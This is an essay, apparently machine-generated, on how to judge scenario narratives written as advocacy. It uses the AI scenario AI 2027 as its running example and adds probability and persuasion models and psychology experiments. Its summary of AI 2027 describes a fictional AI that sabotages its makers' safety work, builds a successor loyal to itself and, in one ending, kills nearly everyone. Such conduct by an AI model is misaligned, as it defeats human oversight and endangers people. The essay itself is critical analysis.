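# Scenario Narratives as Advocacy: How to Judge Their Credibility

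## What scenario narratives are and who writes them

A scenario narrative is a story about the future, with dates, actors and causes, that runs from the present to one or more end points. Military analysts, oil companies and governments have written them since the middle of the twentieth century, and in recent years a number of authors have written them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some write to help an organisation test its plans. Others write as advocates, which here means that they aim to bring about a decision or policy, whether or not their content is accurate. One text can serve both purposes, and people who write at length about the future of a subject usually have a stake in it. Readers therefore have to decide how far to discount the story, and there is a wider question for society of whether vivid stories leave officials and citizens better or worse informed.

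### Scenarios, forecasts and their relatives

Writers on the future use half a dozen terms loosely. The example of a river town can show how they differ. The town's council must decide whether to raise the flood wall, and a neighbouring country controls a large dam upstream.

- A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that events can later prove right or wrong. "There is a 30% chance that the river tops the wall before 2035" is a forecast.
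- A projection carries a trend or a model forward on a stated assumption. If peak water levels go on rising by two centimetres a year, they will stand 20 centimetres higher in ten years. Whoever makes the projection does not assert that the "if" will hold.
- A scenario describes a course of future events and offers it as possible or plausible, and not necessarily as likely. A wet winter follows a dry one, a sluice gate jams, the mayor puts off repairs until after an election, and one night in February the water comes over. If the story splits at the mayor's decision and follows both choices to the end, it is a branching scenario. If the council tries its building plans against several contrasting stories, it is doing scenario planning.
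- A Delphi study questions experts anonymously, several times over. The council asks twenty hydrologists for an estimate, sends the group's answers back to all of them without names, and asks again. What comes out is a forecast, or a spread of forecasts.
- In a wargame people play opposing sides, and their decisions shape the course of a simulated conflict. Officials play the two governments in a quarrel over the dam. Nobody has written the ending beforehand, and another group of players might reach a different one.

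Real documents mix these. A scenario can contain forecasts, and its author may have run wargames to find out what the characters would do.

Pierre Wack, an economist who directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, used a river to explain how much of the future anyone can forecast. Wack (1985) pointed out in *Scenarios* that once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, an observer knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. He called events that have already occurred but whose consequences are still to come "predetermined elements", and held that there are seldom enough of them to support a single forecast. On this view, a scenario writer sets out what is already settled and then deals with what remains uncertain.

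### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out, so almost anything is possible. A story is plausible if an informed reader can follow it from cause to effect without finding a step that could not happen. Plausibility is a judgement of how coherent a story is, not a numerical estimate. Someone who calls an event probable makes a stronger claim, either that it is more likely than not or that it has some stated chance. A story can be entirely plausible and still very improbable. The jammed gate, the timid mayor and the night in February are each believable, but the chance of a flood with exactly those details is tiny.

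*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former member of Shell's scenario team and a former Shell executive, reports that Shell's planners avoided probabilities and insisted that scenarios be plausible. At first Wack let the team consider any scenario that logic could not rule out, but he later gave this up because too many scenarios passed.

Scenario authors often add the words "this is not a prediction". The disclaimer is usually honest, and it does no harm when a council only wants to test a flood wall, but it makes the text hard to score. Anyone can check a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events, since about thirty of them should happen. A scenario author has named no outcome that would count as a miss, and can call the flood only one possibility if it never comes or claim to have foreseen it if it does. Careful writers do this too.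 Wilkinson and Kupers credit Shell's planners with having to some extent envisioned the oil crises of the 1970s, and just afterwards state that Shell's practice was never really about predicting the future. Authors who want to be held to account can attach probabilities or include dated, measurable claims.

### From RAND to Shell to AI

Histories of the method usually credit Herman Kahn as its founder. He wrote scenarios of nuclear war at RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to civilian subjects. Wilkinson and Kupers add that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The Americans tended to say how likely each future was, while the French asked what ought to happen.

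Wack was working for Shell's French company when he and his colleagues took up Kahn's approach. Their first attempt combined two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Two answers to each gave four scenarios, but Wack found that they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. He then worked with Ted Newland in London to develop the richer stories that Shell became known for after the 1973 oil crisis. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report from about 2003 that traced 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed to Shell's process.

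Today's AI scenarios descend from this work more loosely, through people and techniques. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the best-known one, did scenario planning at the AI company OpenAI. CFG, a European think tank, wrote its own AI scenarios with staff who had done foresight work in the EU. Shell's planners wrote for managers who could question them in person, whereas the AI scenarios are published for everyone. The most widely read AI scenario also offers one good future and one bad one, a pairing Shell's planners avoided. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that managers learn nothing from a perfect future and do not want to spend time on a catastrophic one.

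### *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the running example in what follows. It has five named authors. Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, the small non-profit that produced the text. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who at the time ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting tournament run by RAND. Thomas Larsen did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who had held a fellowship at another policy institute. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

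The story begins in mid-2025, advances a few months at a time through 2026, and then goes month by month through 2027. Charts and footnotes accompany it, and separate papers explain the reasoning on computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security. The main characters are OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By early 2026, OpenBrain's own AI makes its work on algorithms 50% faster. In 2027, China steals an OpenBrain model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company leaders then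 votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story splits here into two endings, which AI Futures Project calls the race ending and the slowdown ending. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals, America and China hand their armies and economies over to AI, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, two members vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, starting with one whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control and go on to settle the solar system, though a tiny group may end up ruling everyone else.

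*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, discarding drafts and starting again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises (a form of wargame) and took comments from more than a hundred people. They first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible, and then a slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say slowing down is the better of the two choices, but they decline to endorse much else in either branch.

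Lifland gave a fuller account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The team wanted a concrete story that others could argue with and that would help people who agreed with it set priorities. They also chose the form because it reaches a wide audience and feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. They wrote a second ending because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were, and thought that two would appeal to more kinds of reader. They tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in a few months, but could not make the politics believable. Accuracy was the declared aim, but the team also considered their audience when shaping the text, and it is to their credit that Lifland was open about this.

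Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors made their story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. They wrote what they thought most likely on the large points but knew that the details were improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI acquires. Choosing the most likely event for every month would have made the story too calm. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of some wild surprise. The most likely month is always a quiet one, yet the chance of at least one surprise over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, and noted that more of them would have given critics more to attack.

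The date in the title also needs careful reading. In a note added in November 2025, AI Futures Project explained that 2027 was the authors' modal year for human-level AI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. If, to use invented figures, the chance of arrival were 5% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the mode would be 2027 and the median 2029, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 would be only 25%. At the launch, Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the story be read as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. He also admitted that changing the year "would be annoying". A reader who saw only the title and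 the words "best guess" could easily have assumed a much higher chance. The nearer predictions are easier to check, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the authors' own grades for the first year.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to hold back superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040. Alexander called it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both scenarios use dated episodes and technical supplements, so readers who see them without labels might not be able to tell which is the forecast and which is the plan.

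### What an author can have at stake

Money is the interest people think of first. An author may own shares, or sell advice, that gain in value if readers believe the story. It is not always obvious whether a story would help or hurt an investment. Astral Codex Ten introduced Jonas Vollmer, who ran operations for the AI Futures Project and was not one of the five named authors, as a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in the AI company Anthropic. Such a stake gains value if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful, but it could lose a great deal if governments slowed AI down.

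An employer can influence a text without paying for it. A current employee is unlikely to publish a story in which the company destroys the world. A former employee is free to, and brings inside knowledge and perhaps the company's habits of thought. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote internal reports on how the race to human-level AI might unfold, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic SE Gyges argues that leaving OpenAI over safety proves one serious disagreement with the company but doesn't show how many of its assumptions the former employee still holds. This is a fair reason to look for errors in those assumptions, though Gyges's argument doesn't identify one.

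The AI Futures Project says its main funders are the grant-maker Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In September 2025 it reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). That money came five months after *AI 2027* was published, so it cannot have paid for that scenario, but one scenario's success helps attract funding for the next. Funders rarely need to dictate conclusions, since they can choose to fund people who already hold them.

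A policy goal affects a story's content more directly. The same funding appeal included plans for meetings with members of Congress, a "playbook" for the US executive branch, and four-hour exercises in which senior officials would play roles such as the president or the head of the leading company. By 2026 the goal was explicit. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo said that delay would give society more time to prepare.

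A forecaster's reputation creates conflicting incentives. Kokotajlo was known for a 2021 scenario that had held up well, and Lifland for his record in forecasting tournaments. People known for accuracy have a reason to be careful, because being publicly wrong would hurt their reputation. But a bold date gets them more attention than a cautious one, and they have a motive to grade their own work generously.

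Sincere conviction also belongs on the list of interests. Kokotajlo left OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as human-level AI drew near, according to the AI Futures Project blog. Neel Nanda, a donor commenting on the group's funding appeal, wrote that Kokotajlo had tried to give up large amounts of money. This is good evidence that he isn't cynical, but it is no evidence that he is right, because deeply worried people notice worrying facts sooner than reassuring ones and are more likely to write a frightening story.

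Any of these interests is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute it. Whether China could steal a model's weights depends on how well the company guards its servers, not on the authors' donors or politics. Suppose the council's flood story came from a firm that builds flood walls. The firm's interest in selling walls would not affect whether the river rises, but the council would still be wise to ask for the gauge readings and to ask which other stories about the river the firm had decided not to write.

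## How far a detailed story from an interested author should move a reader

Suppose the firm that builds flood walls has sent the council a detailed story of the February flood, and will make money if the councillors believe it. The detail makes events less likely to follow the story exactly. The firm's interest is a reason to trust its claims less, but it does not make the gauge readings less reliable. A reader who supplies some estimates can use probability theory to calculate the size of each effect.

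### The price of detail

Under the conjunction rule, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. For example, "the sluice gate jams and the river tops the wall" cannot be more likely than "the river tops the wall", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. People often misjudge this when the extra detail is vivid.

To find the probability of a whole story, a reader multiplies along the chain of events:

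P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given that". The second factor is therefore the chance of the second step if the first has happened, and the last factor is the chance of the last step if all the earlier ones have. A reader can think every step is likely and still have good reason to expect the story to go wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% a step, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

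An author can honestly call a scenario a best guess and still expect it not to happen. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener set out what they called surprise-free projections, which carry current trends forward without any great upset. They warned, in a passage reprinted in Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), that such a projection may be the likeliest of a thousand possibilities and yet have a probability far below one in a hundred: "It could be 'most probable' and still be quite improbable." They also thought that a complete absence of surprises over twenty or thirty years might be the most surprising outcome of all. Lifland made the same point about the quiet months in *AI 2027*.

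### Many stories, one theme

The council needs to know whether to raise the wall, and that doesn't depend on the whole story coming true. If the gate holds and the water comes over in March, the town will still flood, even though the story got those details wrong.

If there are a thousand distinct stories about the river over the next ten years, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the river tops the wall in 300 of them, the chance of a flood is 30%, even though each flood story is very unlikely. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who finds a 6–4 committee vote in 2027 absurdly specific has good reason to doubt that scene, but very little reason to doubt the broader theme that a company might keep using a system it had grounds to distrust. To judge how likely the theme is, a reader should multiply the probabilities of only the steps it requires.

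One flood story does not show how many of the other 999 end in a flood. The reader has to estimate that separately, for instance from how often the river has come close to the top of the wall, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

Multiplying cautious guesses for each step of a story can make the estimate of its overall probability far too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The multiple stage fallacy* in March 2016, when Trump had cleared the first four hurdles. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of clearing the remaining two. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, and he won it.

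Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, traces such results to three errors. Forecasters tend to use each stage's probability as it seems today instead of its probability once all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And because most people avoid extreme figures, a long enough list of stages will push the combined probability of any outcome towards zero, which tempts motivated sceptics to add more stages.

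An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, with a 0.95 probability of clearing each of six hurdles, and a 90% chance of being weak, with a 0.45 probability of clearing each. At the start, the chance of clearing any given hurdle is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50%. Multiplying six of these 50% chances gives 1.6%. The correct chance of clearing all six is 0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or about 8%, five times as much. After four successes, the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of clearing the last two hurdles has risen to 68%. Early successes are evidence about the later stages, and it is hard to account for that evidence in advance.

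Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work, and Yudkowsky had called that estimate a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his figures were already conditional and that no alternative route looked nearly as likely as the main one. He also asked, reasonably, for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One surprising nomination does not discredit a forecasting method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The chain formula is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it.

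An advocate can use the same trick in reverse by listing many routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and readers who find 10% modest may not notice how much the total depends on the number of routes. A long list of stages or routes calls for a second estimate made some other way.

### Putting a number on the author's interest

How much should it count that a particular author has published a story at all? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

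odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, the claim is that the river will top the present wall within ten years, and a councillor gives it a 10% probability before learning of the story. The evidence is only that the author has published a story supporting the claim.

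An advocate might publish with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the councillor's belief rises from 10% to about 11%. Another author might publish with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the belief rises from 10% to 40%.

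| Author | Publishes if true | Publishes if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate who writes almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Advocate who often holds back when the claim is false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Author who seldom raises a false alarm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |

The author in the bottom row is less likely than the advocates to speak up when there is a real danger, but still moves the reader much further, because that author would rarely publish the story if the claim were false. A reader can only guess at these figures, but an author's past conduct helps. If the firm has sent the same warning to forty towns and the water stayed below nearly all their walls, its figure under "Publishes if false" should be high.

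On this arithmetic, an author's interest can reduce the weight of a story almost to zero, but the story becomes evidence for the opposite only if the author was more likely to publish it when the claim was false. A councillor who concludes that the river must be safe because the firm is pushing the flood story makes as real a mistake as one who believes every word.

Interested authors can also be very persuasive when they speak against their interest. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the firm would tell a town its wall is high enough if that is true, and a 0.02 probability if it is false. Hearing the firm say so divides the councillor's odds of a flood by ten, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%.

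Several authors are stronger evidence than one only if they reached their views separately. Ten advocates of the first kind who decided independently would multiply the odds by 1.125¹⁰, about 3.2, and raise the reader's belief from 10% to 27%. If nine of them got their view from reading the tenth, the belief should stay near 11%.

### What an interested author can still get across

The figures in the table rest on assumptions about how the author behaves. Economists have tried to derive that behaviour using models in which an interested sender chooses what to tell a receiver, who then acts. The models differ mainly in what the sender can fake.

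In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the sender knows more than the receiver and both understand each other's aims. Suppose the council knows only that the right addition to the wall is equally likely to be any height from 0 to 100 centimetres. The firm's engineer knows the exact figure, but the firm always wants 10 centimetres more than the town needs. If the council took the engineer's number at face value, the engineer would add 10. If the council subtracted 10 to correct for this, the engineer would add 20, so exact numbers become useless to the council.

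The council can still believe a rough message. Suppose the engineer can say either "30 centimetres at most" or "more than 30", and the council responds by building to the middle of the band, 15 or 65. If the true figure is exactly 30, the firm wants 40, which is 25 away from both options, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. Below 30 the firm prefers the lower wall and above 30 the higher one, so the council can believe either message. If the firm wanted only 2 centimetres more than the true figure, five such bands would be possible. If it wanted at least 25 centimetres more, nothing the engineer said could help the council. Sobel and Crawford prove that, in general, the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in, and that under some further assumptions the receiver does better as the two sides' aims come closer together.

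A bare date in a scenario is close to cheap talk for a reader who cannot examine the reasoning behind it. A reader who knows which way the author leans may conclude "fairly soon" from it, but not "2027". The cheap-talk model fits imperfectly because it has no penalty for being wrong, whereas forecasters with a public record can lose credibility. It also assumes that the receiver knows the size of the sender's bias, which few readers of a scenario do.

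Verifiable disclosure gives the sender less freedom because they can withhold facts but not misreport them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), which builds on the same argument as the economist Sanford Grossman, showed that a sceptical buyer can then force a salesman to reveal everything relevant. If wall builders' products have scored from 1 to 10 in an official test, a builder with a 10 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that a silent builder has at most a 9, so a builder with a 9 shows the certificate too. This continues down the scale until buyers take silence to mean a 1. Buyers need no expertise in walls, but they must assume the worst about anything a builder leaves out.

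This works because the buyer can tell that something is missing, an assumption that Milgrom calls extreme. In a second version of the model, which is closer to a published scenario, the salesman has several observations but the buyer can take in only a few, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A buyer who understands this assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the firm holds twenty records of peak water levels, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 centimetres above normal, and prints the five highest, those five can be expected to average about 86 centimetres, against 50 for the full set. Councillors who know that there are twenty records can allow for this, but those who think there are only five will badly overestimate the river's usual peak, even though every figure they see is accurate.

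Readers can only partly rely on a rival author to supply what the first one left out. Milgrom and Roberts found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition is generally not enough to bring out all the relevant facts when the decision maker does not understand the subject and the parties' motives. A decision maker who does understand them may not need rivals.

Making authors declare their interests does not always help either. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who earns more on some items than on others and reveals facts to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. Once buyers know which items those are, steering stops working, and the seller may reveal less than before. This is a weak argument against disclosing interests, because a scenario author's position is somewhat different and readers cannot allow for an interest they cannot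 see. But it does show that readers still need the facts themselves when an author has declared an interest.

In the Bayesian persuasion model, the sender chooses what to investigate but hides nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the tests and witnesses but must by law report the outcome in full. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones.

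Out of 100 defendants, that means 30 guilty and 30 innocent people have incriminating results. The judge puts the chance of guilt for each of them at exactly one half and, being indifferent between the two verdicts, is assumed to convict. So the judge convicts 60 people, despite knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and knowing exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The verdict is correct in 70 cases, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

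The sender's influence is limited because a rational receiver's beliefs must average out to the starting belief, here 30%, whatever the sender does. In the prosecutor's case, the judge ends up believing there is a 50% chance of guilt in 60% of trials and no chance in the other 40%. The prosecutor still gains because the judge convicts once that chance reaches 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver, including cheap talk and selective disclosure, would give the sender more.

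A wargame is the closest equivalent in scenario work to the prosecutor's investigation. Its designer decides when it starts, who plays and which moves the rules allow, and can then report the outcome truthfully. The reader should ask what the exercise could have shown if the claim were false. The model also assumes that the receiver knows the design and that the sender cannot hide the result. Medical journals try to meet these conditions by refusing to publish trials that nobody registered in advance. An author could come close to meeting them too by announcing ten exercises beforehand and publishing all ten outcomes.

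In a simple example with a lobbying group and a well-meaning politician, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the group should commission either a fully revealing study or none. They note, however, that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or the real stakes differ from those in their example.

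Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, drop the assumption of a fully rational audience. Their persuader offers a way to interpret facts everyone already has, without adding new ones. They imagine an investor assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If every company has the same unknown chance of success, and the investor starts out considering every value equally likely, the investor should give the sixth company a 57% chance. The persuader proposes that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

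The investor in this model judges an interpretation by how well it fits the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the observed run of results has a probability of 1.7% on the first view and 8.3% on the persuader's view. The investor therefore prefers the persuader's view, which fits about five times better, even though the first view is true in the example. The persuader chose the turning point that fitted best after seeing the record. Random data offer many chances to do this, and a longer record may offer even more.

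A careful investor can resist the persuader by remembering how many turning points were available to choose from. With five companies, a break could go in any of four places. If the investor starts with 80% on "no change" and 5% on each possible break, then weights all five views by how well they fit the record, the estimate for the sixth company is about 64%. That is above 57%, because the record contains some evidence of a change, but well below 80%.

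Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that their audience takes no such precautions. Audience members do not come up with their own interpretations, have no prior view of which ones are likely, ignore that the persuader chose one after seeing the data, and do not discount it for coming from a biased expert. The main results stay much the same if biased experts have to meet a stricter test of fit. The persuader's influence is still limited, because an interpretation that fits better makes the facts less surprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. For the same reason, rival persuaders who compete for the best fit tend to keep people from learning from the data.

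This model seems the closest of the four to how a scenario affects its readers. Most of the facts behind an AI scenario, such as test scores or spending on computers, are already public. The author adds an account of which trends will continue and where they will change. In this model, an audience can be worse off on average for accepting such an account, which cannot happen to the fully rational receivers in the other models.

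### The author's word and the author's evidence

The discount for the author's interest applies to whatever the reader has to take on trust. Suppose the firm's report claims that peak water levels have risen by two centimetres a year, that at this rate they will be 20 centimetres higher in ten years, and that a confidential survey found the old wall to be weak.

Anyone can check the first claim against the public gauge, and once a councillor has done so, the firm's honesty no longer affects it. The second is arithmetic. Only the survey depends on the firm's word, and there the councillor should ask how likely the firm would be to report such a finding if the wall were sound. In Bayes' rule, the gauge readings have their own likelihood ratio, which depends on how rivers behave and may be large even when the ratio for the firm's word is close to 1.

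The same holds for a story that points out a danger nobody had thought of. If the councillors put the chance of a flood at 2% because they did not know about the dam upstream, they should revise that figure once they have confirmed that the dam exists and examined how its gates work, even if they first heard of it from a firm that sells flood walls. For someone who had thought an outcome impossible, a single story in which each step could follow from the last is a real reason to reconsider. It may be a smaller reason for someone who had already considered that sequence of events.

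A reader who verifies every fact in a report has still seen only the facts that its author picked, as with the five highest water levels, and so should still discount it somewhat for what was left out. Checkable evidence also helps less if the reader hasn't checked it. Someone who works through the papers behind *AI 2027* can judge the arguments directly, but someone who only notices that the papers exist is still relying on the authors' word, or on the belief that critics would have found any serious error. That belief is sensible when many competent critics have tried and published what they found.

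Detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, but easier to test. There is almost no way to test "AI will become dangerous." If a story specifies a stolen model, a budget and a month, critics can dispute particular steps and anyone can check the dated claims against events. A reader can reasonably think the full story improbable and still prefer it to a vague one as a basis for argument.

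### Stories that never reach the reader

The points above concern a single author and text, but the scenarios people read are not a random sample. Selective publication means that authors release the stories that suit them and leave others unwritten or unpublished. Much of this is innocent, as when an author drops a draft that seems dull, a funder supports people who share its worries, or readers pass on a story that frightened them.

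A story that reaches a reader only because it was the alarming one can lose most of its force as evidence, even if every author is careful. Suppose each of twenty authors publishes with probability 0.6 if a claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A councillor who gives the claim a 10% chance, picks one author in advance and then sees a story from that author should move to 40%. If the councillor hears only that at least one of the twenty has published, that is practically certain if the claim is true, but still about 88% likely (1 − 0.9²⁰) if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, and the councillor should move only to 11%, the same as for the advocate who writes almost regardless of whether the claim is true.

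Knowing how many authors did not publish would restore that force. If twelve of the twenty had published, each judging independently, the evidence for the claim would be very strong. But people who look into a danger and find nothing to write about seldom publish a scenario, so readers usually can't tell how many of them there were.

Of the stories that are published, people are then more likely to remember the ones that come true. If a hundred authors each publish a bold scenario with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will be right, and if the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one is right exceeds 99%. Those few authors will be known for their foresight. Suppose that 10 out of 200 scenarios come true, and that the public remembers 8 of those 10 but only 10 of the 190 failures. Then 44% of the remembered scenarios (8 out of 18) came true, compared with 5% of all scenarios.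 Scenarios are especially prone to this bias because a story offered only as a possibility leaves no clear failure to remember.

One correct scenario is weak evidence of skill until someone has counted the others written at the same time. The evidence is much stronger if the scenario made many separate dated claims and most came true, because that rarely happens by luck. However, claims that all follow from one correct guess about the pace of change should not count as separate successes. People can also judge a genre too harshly when a spectacular failure becomes the example everyone quotes. Listing the scenarios before anyone knows how they turned out, and then scoring all of them, addresses both problems.

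## Experiments on scenarios, estimates and decisions

The councillors in the flood example could multiply probabilities and ask which authors had kept quiet. Most people who read a story about the future do neither. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people respond to such stories, usually by giving one group a story and another only the question, then comparing their answers. These experiments offer little evidence that scenarios make estimates more accurate. The evidence that scenarios help people choose a plan is stronger, though it comes from fewer experiments.

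### A cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about the coming year. Half of them judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. By the conjunction rule the earthquake version cannot be the likelier one, yet the students who read it gave an average of 3.1%, against 2.2% for the plain flood. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

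Three months later Tversky and Kahneman ran the same kind of test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The gap was smaller for a question about oil, where estimates averaged 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices. If so, a story raises estimates most when it supplies a cause that the reader would not have thought of.

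That makes the Istanbul result harder to interpret than it looks. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages cannot both be right, but the conjunction rule does not show which is wrong. Reading about the invasion may have misled one group, or it may have reminded them of a real danger that the others had overlooked, as the council had overlooked the dam upstream. Neither event happened in 1983, but with chances this small, that does not show which average was wrong either.

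Another of their experiments is more conclusive because each participant answered both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second percentage cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for it. Tversky and Kahneman think people tend towards answering an easier question, namely how common heart attacks are among men over 55. In the same way, a reader of the Polish story may partly be judging how likely a break would be if Russia invaded.

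People make the error much less often when they think in counts. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked "how many" instead of "what percentage", only 25% of 117 students made it. Among 360 students who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55, 11% did. A councillor can apply this to the flood story by imagining 100 futures for the town and estimating how many have the river topping the wall, then how many of those also have a jammed gate.

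Adding a motive to an event, like adding a cause, makes it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank, by probability, several possible findings about a secretive importer who had once been convicted of smuggling and was now under police investigation. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the text added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, even though the addition ruled out killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. Scenario authors give motives for nearly everything their characters do, because a story without them would be dull.

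People also tend to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In studies described by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They put homicide at about 5,600 deaths and diabetes at about 1,500, when the true figures were roughly 19,000 and 39,000. Newspapers printed many stories about murders and almost none about diabetes, and the estimates correlated closely with this coverage. Slovic and colleagues point out that the correlation does not show whether the press shaped people's beliefs or catered to them. But they conclude that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates.

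### When every outcome has its own story

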